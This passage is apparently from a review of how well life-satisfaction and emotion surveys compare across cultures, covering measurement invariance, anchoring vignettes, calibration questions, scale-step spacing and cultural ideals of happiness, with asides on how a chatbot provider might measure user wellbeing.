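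The simple correlations vary widely too. Life satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.72 with the other 11 answers in Hong Kong and 0.67 in Japan, but 0.26 in Egypt and 0.23 in Kenya. Health, relationships and money may actually go together more in Hong Kong than in Kenya. Or people in Hong Kong may tend to give similar numbers to every question, or answers in Kenya may contain more random error. In Hong Kong, even the answers about giving up happiness now for more later had an average correlation of 0.61 with the rest, which makes a general answering habit more plausible. Zambelli and colleagues can't separate these explanations with one round of answers, and representative sampling doesn't help because it only affects who is asked.

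### What the ladder brings to mind

The World Happiness Report's ranking is based on a single question, the Cantril ladder. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,581 British adults to the original question or one of four reworded versions. One version removed the image of the ladder, and another also removed the words "bottom" and "top". The last two made both changes and also replaced "the best possible life", one with the happiest life and the other with the most harmonious life. After answering, participants described in their own words what the top of the scale meant to them. They also rated their position in society on a separate scale.

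| Version of the question | Words about power or money | Association with perceived social status |
|---|---|---|
| Original ladder | 17% | 0.54 |
| No ladder | 11% | 0.43 |
| No ladder, "bottom" or "top" | 7% | 0.43 |
| Most harmonious life | 5% | 0.35 |

The ladder's wording therefore makes people think more about wealth and power. Without the ladder, people still mentioned money, but more often as security than as riches, and they wrote more about health and family. Participants also wanted to be slightly lower on the original scale than on the others, so not all of them treated the top as ideal.

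The effect is easy to overstate. More than 80% of the words people used for the original question had nothing to do with power or money. A statistical model distinguished the original descriptions from the no-ladder ones only somewhat better than chance. The difference between associations of 0.54 and 0.43 is also within the range that chance could produce, though the difference from the happiness version (0.31) is not.

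Earlier research found that ladder scores closely follow national income, and the experiment by Nilsson and colleagues suggests that the ladder's wording may be part of the reason. If the ladder makes people think of wealth equally in every country, the ranking is still consistent, but it gives material success more weight than a broader question about wellbeing would. If the effect is stronger in some countries than in others, the ranking also compares people who are in effect answering different questions. The study covered only people in the United Kingdom, so researchers would need to repeat it in other countries to tell which is the case.

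### Comparisons the evidence supports

Small differences between countries' average scores mean little. In the 65-nation ranking, the three lowest groups were at most 0.19 standard deviations below the United Kingdom. If answers vary within a country about as much as they do in the Dutch panel, that is roughly 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, which a slightly stronger word in a translation could explain. Translation could explain the lead of the top three groups only if both anchor statements were off by about 1.4 points. A real difference between respondents is more likely there, but because they were volunteers, it may not reflect a difference between the countries.

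Comparisons between groups within a country are better supported if the groups answer in the same language and by the same method. In Namibia, the English speakers scored almost a point higher than the others on the four-statement scale. Their greater wealth may explain the gap, but they also wrote their answers down, while the others spoke to an interviewer. Hopwood and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in method alone could have raised the English speakers' scores.

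Researchers can compare the factors associated with life satisfaction across countries more reliably than they can compare its level. In the 65-nation data, people who felt financially more secure than others their age were more satisfied, and this explained about 9% of the variation within national groups. The same distinction applies to other questionnaires. *Measurement Invariance of Personal Well-Being Index (PWI-8) Across 26 Countries* tested a scale covering separate areas of life on 5,731 students and concluded that researchers can use it to study the factors associated with satisfaction in every country, but can't compare raw scores between countries.

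A chatbot provider could analyse each country separately, as the Global Flourishing Study does. It would randomly assign users in each country to the new system or the old one, then measure the difference in satisfaction between the two groups. Unequal intercepts between countries would cancel out of that difference. To compare the size of the benefit between countries, the provider would still need equal loadings. The five-statement scale comes much closer to meeting that requirement than to having equal intercepts.

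## Reports of feelings across cultures

Mood apps and experience-sampling studies ask people how they feel, not how they judge their lives, so tests of the Satisfaction With Life Scale can't show whether mood data are comparable across cultures. That scale uses full sentences, and a respondent who finds one word odd can often guess the meaning from the rest. Questions about feelings usually consist of a single word, such as "calm" or "upset", so a poor translation distorts the answers more. Feelings also pass quickly, so people who answer later have to rely on memory. Most societies also have ideas about which feelings are proper, which may affect what people report.

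### Emotion words in translation

The most popular questionnaire about feelings is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), which has ten words for positive states and ten for negative ones. Jovanović, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Positive and negative emotional experiences in adolescents across 32 countries*, consider it a questionable choice for cross-cultural research. Most of its words describe high-energy states, such as "excited" and "jittery", which Western cultures value more. Some, such as "alert" and "strong", are not emotions, while "happy" and "sad" are missing.

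"Alert" also causes trouble in translation. Parra-Gaete, Vinueza-Cabezas and Bourgeat-Salazar (2025), in *Measurement invariance and differential item functioning*, gave the Spanish version to 918 young adults in Ecuador and had to drop "alerta" because it was only weakly related to the other positive words. They suspect people there understood it differently.

Many words for specific emotions translate better than ratings of pleasantness or arousal (how activated people feel). *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) compared how English and Japanese speakers rated the feelings that videos evoked in them. The two groups' ratings correlated above 0.9 for "fear", "sadness", "amusement" and several other words, but at 0.74 for pleasantness and close to zero for arousal. In three of the smartphone studies that de Vries and colleagues reviewed, participants marked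 their mood on a grid of pleasantness and arousal.

Even a correlation of 0.9 shows only that both groups put the videos in a similar order. It would be just as high if Japanese speakers had rated every video one point lower.

Translating an English list can also miss feelings that English has no word for. *Emotions across Cultures and Methods* (Scollon, Diener and colleagues, 2004) added local emotion words to its questionnaires in Japan and India, but this barely changed the conclusions. Pride, which is on the PANAS list of positive emotions as "proud", was more of a problem because cultural differences in pride did not follow the pattern for other positive emotions.

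The broad division into pleasant and unpleasant feelings seems to hold almost everywhere. Kuppens, Diener and Kim-Prieto (2006), in *Universal Intracultural and Intercultural Dimensions of the Recalled Frequency of Emotional Experience*, analysed how often 9,300 people in 48 nations remembered feeling various emotions. Positive and negative affect were the main dimensions on which people within a nation differed, and accounted for 40% of the variation in the data. This supports measuring the two dimensions in every country, but it doesn't show that countries' averages are comparable.

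### Tests of the main scales

The PANAS does not reliably meet even configural invariance, the weakest level. Kasten, Burgard and colleagues pooled 76 samples with 54,976 people in *A meta‐analytic investigation of the factor structure of the PANAS*. The original model, with two unrelated dimensions, fitted rather poorly (CFI 0.884), and the structure of the answers differed greatly between the English original and translations.

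*Rasch Analysis and Interval‐Level Scaling of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule* (Adu, 2026) reports a more favourable result from 1,000 people in Germany, Ghana, India and New Zealand. Both halves of the questionnaire fit satisfactorily, but only after Adu combined related words into pairs, which can hide differences between the words. The study was also an easy test of translation, since everyone outside Germany answered in English.

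Diener and co-authors designed the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience to work across cultures. Its twelve words are common, and half are as general as "good" and "unpleasant". Jovanović and colleagues tested it on adolescents aged 14 to 19, and Jovanović (2022) reports an earlier test on adults. Sortheix and Weber (2023), in *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales*, examined similar questions in the European Social Survey, the only one of the three datasets with random samples in every country.

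| Source | People | Countries | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | 17,489 adolescents | 32 | All words except "good" | No |
| Jovanović | 12,635 adults | 13 | All words except "sad", "afraid" and "angry" | The same words (tested together with loadings) |
| Sortheix and Weber | About 100,000, in two rounds | Up to 29 per round | Nearly all | Only for some questions |

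Among the adolescents, requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by 0.050, five times the usual limit. The researchers then used the alignment method and found that 9.5% of the loadings and intercepts differed between countries, which they consider low enough to compare averages. That conclusion depends on the method's assumption that a few large differences are more likely than many small ones. It also excludes Macau, where the twelve words did not form the expected two scales.

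"Happy", "negative" and "bad" had comparable loadings and intercepts in all 31 remaining countries. The intercept for "afraid" differed in nine countries and the one for "angry" in eight, and both words had also failed the test among adults. These differences may come from translation, but people in a dangerous place may also really be afraid more often than equally unhappy people elsewhere. The intercept for "afraid" would differ in either case, so a researcher who drops the word to make the scale comparable might remove a real difference between the countries.

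Sortheix and Weber dropped the survey item "felt calm and peaceful" because answers to it also partly reflected negative affect. The remaining positive questions, about being happy, enjoying life and having a lot of energy, are comparable enough across countries for some purposes but no longer cover quiet contentment. Another researcher had used the same three questions from the same survey but ranked the countries differently, which Sortheix and Weber attribute to choices made in the analysis.

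Analysts have even more freedom in how they score the Gallup World Poll. Gallup asks people whether they had certain experiences the day before, and calculates its Negative Experience Index from the share of "yes" answers about pain, worry, stress, sadness and anger. Its positive index includes being well rested and being treated with respect. Jovanović and colleagues point out that other researchers build their scores from different sets of these questions, so their results are hard to compare.

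### Norms about what to feel

*Adherence to Emotion Norms Is Greater in Individualist Cultures* (Vishkin, Kitayama and colleagues, 2022) defines emotion norms as social norms about how people should feel. It builds on a 2001 study by Michael Eid and Ed Diener, who asked people in the United States, Australia, China and Taiwan how desirable and appropriate eight emotions were. Americans and Australians agreed more among themselves about positive emotions, especially pride, than people in China and Taiwan did. The results for negative emotions were unclear.

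Vishkin and colleagues extended the question to the feelings people report having, using data from over 200,000 people in 69 countries. In more individualist countries, people reported more similar feelings, and those who deviated from the national average were less satisfied with their lives. Answers would also look more alike if people in individualist countries avoided the ends of a scale. To rule this out, the researchers ran the same analysis on personal values, where this habit should have the same effect.

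A norm can affect reported feelings in two ways. If people think they ought to be cheerful, they may seek out cheerful company and actually feel better, or they may feel no different but hesitate to admit a bad mood. If the norm changes the average feeling by *a* points on the scale and the willingness to report it by *c* points, the average answer shifts by *a* + *c*. Researchers therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether a gap of 0.5 points between two countries comes from feeling, reporting or both.

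Some evidence suggests that norms affect the feelings themselves. *Emotions in "the world"*, a study of anger and shame in the United States and Belgium, found that everyday situations seemed to encourage the emotions that fit each culture's goals. They promoted anger and discouraged shame in the United States, but promoted shame in Belgium. However, the study relied on participants' perceptions of how often these situations occur, and norms could influence those perceptions too.

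An invariance test can't separate *a* from *c* either. It can't detect any uniform shift, including one from a norm that raises the answers to all the pleasant words equally. If the norm raises only the answers to "proud", the test flags that word but doesn't show whether people feel prouder or just say so more readily. To separate the two, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what people are willing to report. Some psychologists infer mood from how cheerful or gloomy people find made-up words, but those scores must also be comparable across languages.

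### In the moment and in memory

Norms and beliefs could also shape what people remember. When asked how they felt over a long period, people tend to rely on a general idea of how happy they are instead of recalling particular occasions. If some cultures encourage people to see themselves as happier than others do, recalled feelings could differ more across cultures than the feelings did at the time.

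Scollon and colleagues tested this with 416 Japanese, Indian, Asian American, Hispanic and European American students. The students first rated how often they had felt eight emotions over the past month. For the next week, an alarm sounded five times a day, and they rated each emotion at that moment from 0 to 6. Afterwards, they recalled how they had felt during the week.

In all five groups, students' ratings of the previous month helped predict what they recalled about the week, even after accounting for what they had reported during it. Two students who gave the same reports during the week could therefore remember it differently, depending on how happy they thought they generally were. Memory may not fully explain this, because someone who tends to pick high numbers would do so in both questionnaires.

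In the study by Scollon and colleagues, the cultural groups came out in a similar order whether students reported their feelings in the moment, recalled them or described the past month. If the differences between groups also appear in momentary reports, faulty memory can't explain most of them. But Scollon and colleagues cite an earlier study by Oishi that found no difference in momentary emotion between Asian Americans and European Americans, two groups that usually differ when they describe their wellbeing in general. The study by Scollon and colleagues had only 33 Asian Americans and 46 European Americans. With groups that small, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, or hide a real gap of that size.

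Recent work on memory hasn't settled the question. *Self-Defining Memories and Well-Being in European American and Chinese Emerging Adults* (2026) found that European Americans rated the positive emotions in important memories as more intense than Chinese participants did, while ratings of negative emotions did not differ. The events happened when participants were about 15, and the study had no record from that time to compare the memories with. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026) predicts that anger will affect memory more strongly in Americans and shame will affect it more strongly in Japanese people, but researchers have not yet tested this.

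Asking people how they feel in the moment reduces one source of error, but the words still need translating, and people may still hesitate to admit to a feeling they consider improper. People also use rating scales differently. Scollon and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever a student rated it above 0, so a student who marks 1 for the slightest sadness will seem sad much more often than one who marks 0 for the same feeling.

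### Mixed feelings and balance scores

A balance score, which subtracts unpleasant feelings from pleasant ones, loses little information if people who often feel good rarely feel bad. Among the adolescents, the correlation between pleasant and unpleasant feelings was −0.75 in Croatia, but 0.02 in Japan and 0.20 in Bangladesh. Among the adults in the 13-country study, Jovanović found the weakest negative correlations in China, India and Japan.

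The usual explanation is that many people in East Asia see good and bad feelings as compatible, while people in the West see them as opposites. The data only partly fit this account. The correlation between good and bad feelings was similar in Indonesia (−0.49) and Germany (−0.44), and only −0.16 in South Africa. Among German adults it was −0.82, so a sample's age or how researchers recruited it can matter as much as the country.

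Answering habits can also make feelings look less opposed than they are. Suppose the true correlation is *r*, and that some people give higher numbers to every word, pleasant or unpleasant. If this habit has variance *v*, measured relative to the variance of each feeling, the observed correlation is

(*r* + *v*)/(1 + *v*)

With *r* = −0.6 and *v* = 0.5, the observed correlation is −0.07, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that good and bad feelings are almost unrelated.

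A correlation near zero over four weeks also doesn't show that people have mixed feelings at any one moment, since someone could be joyful one week and miserable the next. Momentary reports are better evidence. Jovanović and colleagues cite a study in which European and Hispanic Americans were more similar to each other than either group was to Asian Americans in the link between momentary positive and negative emotions.

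How much a balance score loses depends on the correlation. Each half of the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience gives a total from 6 to 30. A person with 24 for pleasant feelings and 18 for unpleasant ones has a balance of 6, and so does a person with 12 and 6, whose emotional life is much quieter. If pleasant and unpleasant feelings vary equally between people, the balance captures a share of their combined variation equal to

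(1 − *r*)/2

Subtraction keeps 88% of the variation in Croatia, 49% in Japan and 40% in Bangladesh. It removes the rest, which is variation in how much people feel overall.

Indonesian adolescents were among the highest on both positive and negative affect, and Dutch adolescents were among the lowest on both. Subtracting negative affect from positive to get a balance is right if Indonesians just choose higher numbers, because it cancels that habit, but it hides a difference between the two countries if Indonesians really feel more of both. Researchers can't tell which is true from the balance alone, so they should report the two totals as well. A provider that trains a chatbot on the balance would also be assuming that one more point of pleasant feeling is worth exactly as much as one point less of unpleasant feeling.

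### What is missing for experience sampling

Nearly all the invariance tests described here use questionnaires that people filled in once. About two-thirds of the German adults in the 13-country study came from experience-sampling projects, but the analysis used the questionnaire they completed at the start, not their answers to the prompts.

Most existing smartphone studies ask only one question about happiness, so researchers can't run these tests on them. The samples are also geographically narrow. Of the 47 single-country studies that de Vries and colleagues reviewed, four were in East Asia and none were in Africa or Latin America.

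Feelings differ between people and also vary from hour to hour within the same person, and two feelings can be related differently at these two levels. Momentary data therefore need to be tested for comparability across countries at both levels, whereas one-off questionnaires can test only differences between people. For example, people who are happier in general may also be more energetic in every country, but people may feel more energetic at their happier moments in only some countries. A mood app that treats energy as a sign of happiness would then track changes in a person's happiness well in some countries and poorly in others. No large study appears to have tested both levels across many countries. Such a study would have to ask about several emotions at each prompt, in several languages, and recruit people in the same way everywhere.

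## Putting answers on a common scale

Invariance tests miss a habit of answering every question with higher numbers. Researchers can measure this habit by asking everyone to rate the same thing, such as an invented person's life or the darkness of a grey circle. Differences in the ratings suggest that people use the scale differently.

Fabian (2024) lists three assumptions behind standard statistical work on life satisfaction: different people use the scale the same way, each person uses it the same way over time, and every step on it represents the same difference in satisfaction. Researchers have tested all three.

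### Habits of answering

Some people favour the ends of a scale, while others stay near the middle. Suppose two people have the same true satisfaction, 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. One doubles the distance from the midpoint and answers 9, while the other halves it and answers 6. If both were at 3, they would answer 1 and 4. A habit of choosing extremes therefore raises the average in a country where most people are satisfied and lowers it where most are dissatisfied.

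Some people agree with almost any statement. This habit raises scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, because agreeing with any of its five statements counts as satisfaction. Survey designers often word half their statements the opposite way so that the habit's effects cancel out. That works only if people agree equally readily with both kinds of statement. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) say they believe nobody has tested this assumption. They also cite a finding that countries' average wellbeing scores are related to the pass marks their schools use, presumably because both reflect local norms about numbers.

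People in different countries can rate the same life very differently. *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, 2011) uses answers from 5,606 people in ten countries who took part in SHARE, a survey of Europeans aged 50 and over. Respondents read about Carry, a 72-year-old widow with her own house, a modest income, many friends and painful arthritis. Nearly 80% of the Danes thought she would be satisfied or very satisfied with her life, compared with fewer than 40% of the French.

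### Anchoring vignettes

Descriptions like Carry's are called anchoring vignettes. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced them in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* as a way to correct people's answers about themselves. Respondents rate themselves, then rate several invented people on the same scale. The researcher finds where each respondent's self-rating falls among the ratings that respondent gave the invented people.

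In the simplest version, with two vignettes and no random error, the corrected answer is

(own answer − rating of vignette 1)/(rating of vignette 2 − rating of vignette 1)

Suppose Ana rates the two described lives 4 and 8 and her own life 7. Her corrected answer is (7 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.75, so she places herself three-quarters of the way from the worse life to the better one. Bo rates the described lives 5 and 6 and his own life 6, which gives (6 − 5)/(6 − 5) = 1. Bo gave his own life a lower number than Ana gave hers, but his corrected answer is higher because he considers himself as well off as the person in the better life.

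When a question has few answer categories, researchers record whether people's answers about themselves are below, equal to or above their rating of each vignette. King and colleagues did this in 2002 with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party, yet they reported having less say than the Chinese did. Respondents also rated how much say five invented people had in getting the government to address their lack of clean drinking water. Moses, the one with the least influence, can't vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. After the correction, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

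Angelini and colleagues applied a statistical version of the method to life satisfaction, using the vignette about Carry and a second one about John, a recent widower with heart problems. They compared countries after adjusting for health, wealth, family contact and other circumstances. Denmark ranked first and Italy last without the vignettes, but when the vignettes were used, the Danes and Italians no longer differed significantly, and the Netherlands ranked first and the Czech Republic last. They also estimated that if everyone had used the Danish cut-offs between categories, more than 95% of respondents in every country would have called themselves satisfied or very satisfied. With the Italian cut-offs, the share in Poland would have been about 60%.

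### Do people read the vignettes alike?

The correction depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the described person's situation the same way, apart from random error. Response consistency means that people use the scale for themselves as they use it for the people in the vignettes. Response consistency would fail if, for example, someone judged satisfaction with their own life by a stricter standard than they used for Carry's.

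To test vignette equivalence, Angelini and colleagues checked whether respondents ranked John and Carry in the same order. In every country, at least 89% gave answers consistent with Carry being more satisfied than John. The test is weak because the French could see both lives as harder than the Danes do and still rank them in the same order.

To test response consistency, the researchers looked at people whose circumstances resembled John's. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their ratings of John rose as the resemblance grew closer, from 0.09 at first to 0.80 among the few closest matches. But a correlation would miss a constant gap, such as everyone rating John one point lower than themselves. Researchers can run a better test when what people are rating can be counted. In a study of drinking that Angelini and colleagues cite, correcting people's ratings with vignettes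 brought the ratings more in line with the number of drinks those people reported.

The economist Angus Deaton has objected that respondents may differ in how well they can imagine the described person's situation. They may also fill in missing details from their own lives. Consistent with this worry, Benjamin and colleagues found that people's average ratings of vignettes correlated at 0.39 with their average answers about their own wellbeing, while their ratings of simple pictures correlated at only 0.12. If happy people imagine John with a family as warm as their own, they will rate him higher, and the correction will remove part of a real difference in happiness.

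Vignettes correct for differences in what people value as well as in how they use numbers. An Italian may rate John low because life without a wife seems bleak, not because Italians avoid high scores. Diener meant respondents to judge their lives by their own standards, so it is debatable whether researchers should remove differences in values. The Danish and Italian results show that a ranking can depend on how people judge the same life, but they don't establish that the corrected ranking is the true one.

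### Calibration questions

Benjamin and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems with calibration questions, which ask about something that should be the same for everyone. Of their 18 questions, nine were vignettes about narrow matters, such as being able to remember things, and nine were visual, such as "How dark is this circle?" People answered on the same slider from 0 to 100 that they used for questions about their own wellbeing.

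The answers let the researchers estimate two numbers for each person:

*Y* = *a* + *b* × *w*

Here *w* is the number an average respondent would give for the same state. The shift *a* raises or lowers all of a person's answers, and the stretch *b* spreads them out or squeezes them together.

Suppose average respondents rate two circles 40 and 80, while Chen rates them 50 and 70. Chen's stretch is (70 − 50)/(80 − 40) = 0.5, and the shift is 50 − 0.5 × 40 = 30. If Chen reports a life satisfaction of 65, the common-scale value is (65 − 30)/0.5 = 70.

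A small error in one answer can change this result considerably. If Chen had rated the second circle 66, the stretch would be 0.4, the shift 34 and the corrected satisfaction 77.5. Real errors are larger, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for a single answer. Benjamin and colleagues consider corrections for individuals too noisy to be useful even with 18 questions, so they correct averages and associations for groups instead. A chatbot provider could therefore adjust the results for a large group of users, but not an individual user's follow-up.

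The main sample was 3,358 American online workers who passed quality checks. For something that the average respondent would rate about 60, people's scale-use habits alone typically shifted the rating up or down by 8 points. For 95% of people, the stretch was between 0.4 and 1.6, so where the average respondent would report a difference of 10 points, they would report one of 4 to 16. Age, income, education and similar traits explained only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch, so weighting a sample to match a census wouldn't remove most of these differences.

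The correction made little difference to how life satisfaction was related to income, marriage and other characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. Different groups use the scale similarly near 70, which is about the average rating for life satisfaction, but they differ more near 55, about the average for not feeling anxious.

As a check, participants rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and also gave their height in feet and inches. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the standardised link between the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after correction, although part of the rise comes from removing random error.

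Visual questions about a grey circle are easier to translate than a widow's life story, so they might suit comparisons between cultures. However, this study tested them only in the United States. They also capture only the habits of scale use that people carry over from rating circles to rating life satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common across topics.

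### When the steps are unequal

Even if everyone used a scale identically, comparing averages would still require knowing how far apart the answers are. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that this makes it almost impossible to rank two groups by average happiness without strong assumptions. Consider two invented groups:

| Group | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if coded 1, 2, 3 | Average if coded 1, 2, 4 |
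|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 | 2.35 |

Group A is happier if the steps are equal, but group B is happier if the step from "pretty" to "very happy" is twice as large as the one below it. The answers alone don't show which spacing is right.

Researchers often assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. The ranking is then secure only if the groups have exactly the same variance. Suppose that happiness has mean *μ* and variance *σ*² on one scale, and that the right scale is the exponential of *c* times that one. Average happiness is then

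exp(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2)

The variance matters more as *c* grows. If one group has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.2, the second group is happier on average whenever *c* is above 1. If the group with the higher mean also had the larger variance, a rescaling that curves in the opposite direction would reverse the order.

*The Sad Truth About HappinessScales* re-examines nine findings, including comparisons between countries, the effects of marriage and disability, and the dip in happiness in middle age. None of them could be established without assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

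One reply is to compare medians instead of averages, because the person in the middle stays in the middle under any rescaling that preserves people's order. But medians don't measure how much better off one group is, and on a coarse scale two countries will often have the same median answer.

Another reply is that the rescalings needed to reverse a result are often implausible. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measure how uneven the steps are by dividing the standard deviation of their sizes by its largest possible value. Equal steps score 0, and a scale where one step covers the whole range scores 1. In the table, B overtakes A once the upper step is more than 1.5 times the lower one, which corresponds to a score of 0.2.

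To find out how uneven the steps between numbers plausibly are, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom to place the numbers from 0 to 10 on a line, spaced as they had understood them when rating their life satisfaction. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average unevenness was 0.17, and values above 0.5 were rare. About a third said they had meant the steps to be equal.

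The researchers then re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, which contained 28,522 estimates. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some rescaling, but only about 25% could if the rescaling's unevenness was at most 0.2. Within that limit, almost none of the papers' main results that were statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed.

The size of an effect is less certain than its direction. Using American data, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated that offsetting the loss of life satisfaction associated with unemployment would take about $226,000 a year in extra income. Allowing for an unevenness of 0.2 turned this estimate into a range of $186,000 to $312,000.

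People's later actions also suggest that the steps are fairly even. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2022 study by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald, which found that people's likelihood of leaving a job or home rose in nearly a straight line as their reported satisfaction with it fell. If the step from 2 to 3 represented a far larger change in feeling than the step from 7 to 8, it should reduce leaving far more. This reasoning assumes that leaving rises steadily with felt dissatisfaction.

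Together, these replies answer Bond and Lang well for large, precisely estimated effects within the countries studied. They support comparisons between countries less well, because Kaiser and Lepinteur apply the same rescaling to everyone in an analysis. If Danes and Italians space the steps differently, a ranking could be wrong even though each group's steps are nearly equal in size.

### Changes in scale use over time

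Comparing a person's answers before and after an event cancels out a constant shift, but not a change in how that person uses the scale. Benjamin and colleagues repeated their calibration questions with 2,472 people after a median of seven weeks. About 89% of the variation in stretch persisted, but only 55% of the variation in shift. Changes in shift of that size would typically move a person's answer by about 7 points out of 100 between the two surveys, even if their wellbeing stayed the same. Random changes average out over many people, but changes that an event causes in everyone do not.

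After a major life event, reported wellbeing tends to move part of the way back to its earlier level. Psychologists usually conclude that people have adapted and their feelings have recovered, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that people may instead have changed how they use the scale. Someone who has been seriously ill may now rate an ordinary day an 8 when they would once have rated it a 6.

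A changing scale can hide improvement too. The forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* gives a made-up example in which people rate their lives 5 before receiving help and 5.5 afterwards. Looking back, they say the earlier 5 should have been a 3. If they are right, their satisfaction rose by 2.5 points, not 0.5. But people who have worked hard in therapy may remember their earlier lives as worse than they were, which would make the 2.5-point figure too high.

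Randomised trials remove changes in scale use that affect both groups equally, but not those that the treatment causes. A chatbot might encourage its users to judge their lives by a gentler standard, and they would then report higher satisfaction than the comparison group. Asking both groups to rate grey circles before and after the trial could show whether the chatbot's users had started giving higher numbers in general, but not whether they had changed their idea of a good life.

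## How happy people in different cultures want to be

Making satisfaction scores comparable across cultures would not show how high a score people want, because that depends on what they value. Even if a 7 expressed the same satisfaction in Japan as in Germany, researchers wouldn't know whether a person at 7 wants to reach 10. One person may think of 10 as the ideal life, while another may think 8 is enough and be unwilling to give up anything to go higher.

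### Ideal life satisfaction

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) argue that wanting as much happiness as possible is especially typical of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They combined two datasets that together cover more than 60 countries. Diener and co-authors published the older one in 2000, with 7,167 people in 41 countries. The newer one has 12,819 people in 49 countries.

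In both datasets, people answered the Satisfaction With Life Scale for themselves and for an imagined ideal. The newer survey asked how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with each of the five statements, on a scale from 1 to 9. Almost everyone (97%) put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15% chose the maximum. More than 70% rated the ideal above their own current satisfaction. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but didn't want to be happier.

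The level of happiness people considered ideal differed widely between countries. In Germany and Iceland, about 85% of people thought the ideal was at least "very happy". In Bhutan, Ghana, Japan, Nigeria and Pakistan, 70% or more chose a lower level. The average ideal was 7.5 in Northwestern European countries and 6.5 in the other countries.

Krys and colleagues then built an index of how WEIRD each country is from its individualism, schooling, technology, income and democracy. The index correlated at 0.56 with the country's average ideal. Countries with more satisfied people also had higher ideals, but controlling for actual satisfaction only lowered the correlation to 0.51. Single traits gave less consistent results. In the newer data, for example, the correlation with democracy fell to 0.15 after the same adjustment, a value chance could easily produce.

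Latin Americans and Northwestern Europeans both report high satisfaction with their lives, but the level of satisfaction people consider ideal is significantly lower on average in Latin America. A researcher who saw only the scores for actual satisfaction would think that people in the two regions were equally close to the life they want.

### Could answering habits explain the gap?

Since most ideals are above the midpoint, a habit of choosing the ends of a scale would make a country's average ideal too high. Krys and colleagues point out that this habit is weaker in WEIRD countries and strongest in regions with low or middling ideals. Correcting for it would therefore widen the gap between those regions and Northwestern Europe.

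This is a good reply for Latin America, but it doesn't cover countries where people avoid the ends of the scale. Earlier research found this habit among East Asian students, and it could make Japan's ideal look lower than it is. Controlling for actual satisfaction helps somewhat, because a habit that lowers both answers will partly cancel out. The ideal version also uses the same five statements as the ordinary scale, whose intercepts differ between countries, so small gaps between countries' ideals are weak evidence of real differences.

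### Countries, students and the Gulf Stream

Krys and colleagues warn against applying these country-level correlations to individuals. People drink more alcohol in countries with higher ideals, for example, but this doesn't show that the people with the highest ideals are the ones drinking. The link also weakens once the researchers control for how WEIRD a country is. Ideals vary within countries too. In Iceland, 16% of people put the ideal below "very happy", and in Bhutan more than 18% put it at "very happy" or above. A chatbot provider that inferred a user's ideal from nationality would often be wrong.

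Many of the respondents were students, including those in the older dataset. Students in a poor country are usually less typical of its population than students in a rich one, so the gap between the general populations could be larger or smaller than the gap in the data.

Several Western countries also don't fit the pattern. In the newer data, Australia had one of the lowest ideals, and the United States ranked below Mexico and Guatemala. The evidence for high ideals is much better for Northwestern Europe than for the West as a whole.

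Krys and colleagues explain the pattern by climate. The Gulf Stream carries warm water towards Northwestern Europe, so the coldest month averages about 3°C in Paris but −18°C in Vladivostok, which is further south. They argue that mild winters lengthened the growing season and cool summers limited disease, and that people who struggled less to survive could then make happiness an ideal. They report a correlation of 0.53 between ideal levels of happiness and an index that combines a cool, wet climate with safety from disease and natural disasters.

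This explanation is much more speculative than the finding. Neighbouring countries share religions, trade and political history as well as a climate, and any of these could have shaped their ideals. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which a benign environment makes societies WEIRD, and WEIRD societies then idealize happiness. The data are consistent with that sequence, but present-day correlations can't establish what happened over many centuries.

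### How much of other good things people want

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), asked people to choose their own ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100. For happiness, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". The first study had 2,392 people in nine places. The second had 5,650 people in 27 places, counting only those who passed its checks.

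Average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose perfect happiness. Even when offered a magic pill that gave eternal youth, only 29% wanted to live forever, and the median lifespan people chose was 120 years.

Hornsey and colleagues expected lower ideals in cultures they call holistic, which are shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. These traditions teach that good and bad depend on each other, that circumstances keep changing, and that a person is part of a wider whole. Someone who expects sadness to follow happiness has less reason to aim for endless happiness. In the second study, people in holistic cultures averaged 72 across the five goods, compared with 78 for people elsewhere, and they averaged lower on each of the five.

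The researchers had three reasons to think that this wasn't just a habit of avoiding high numbers:

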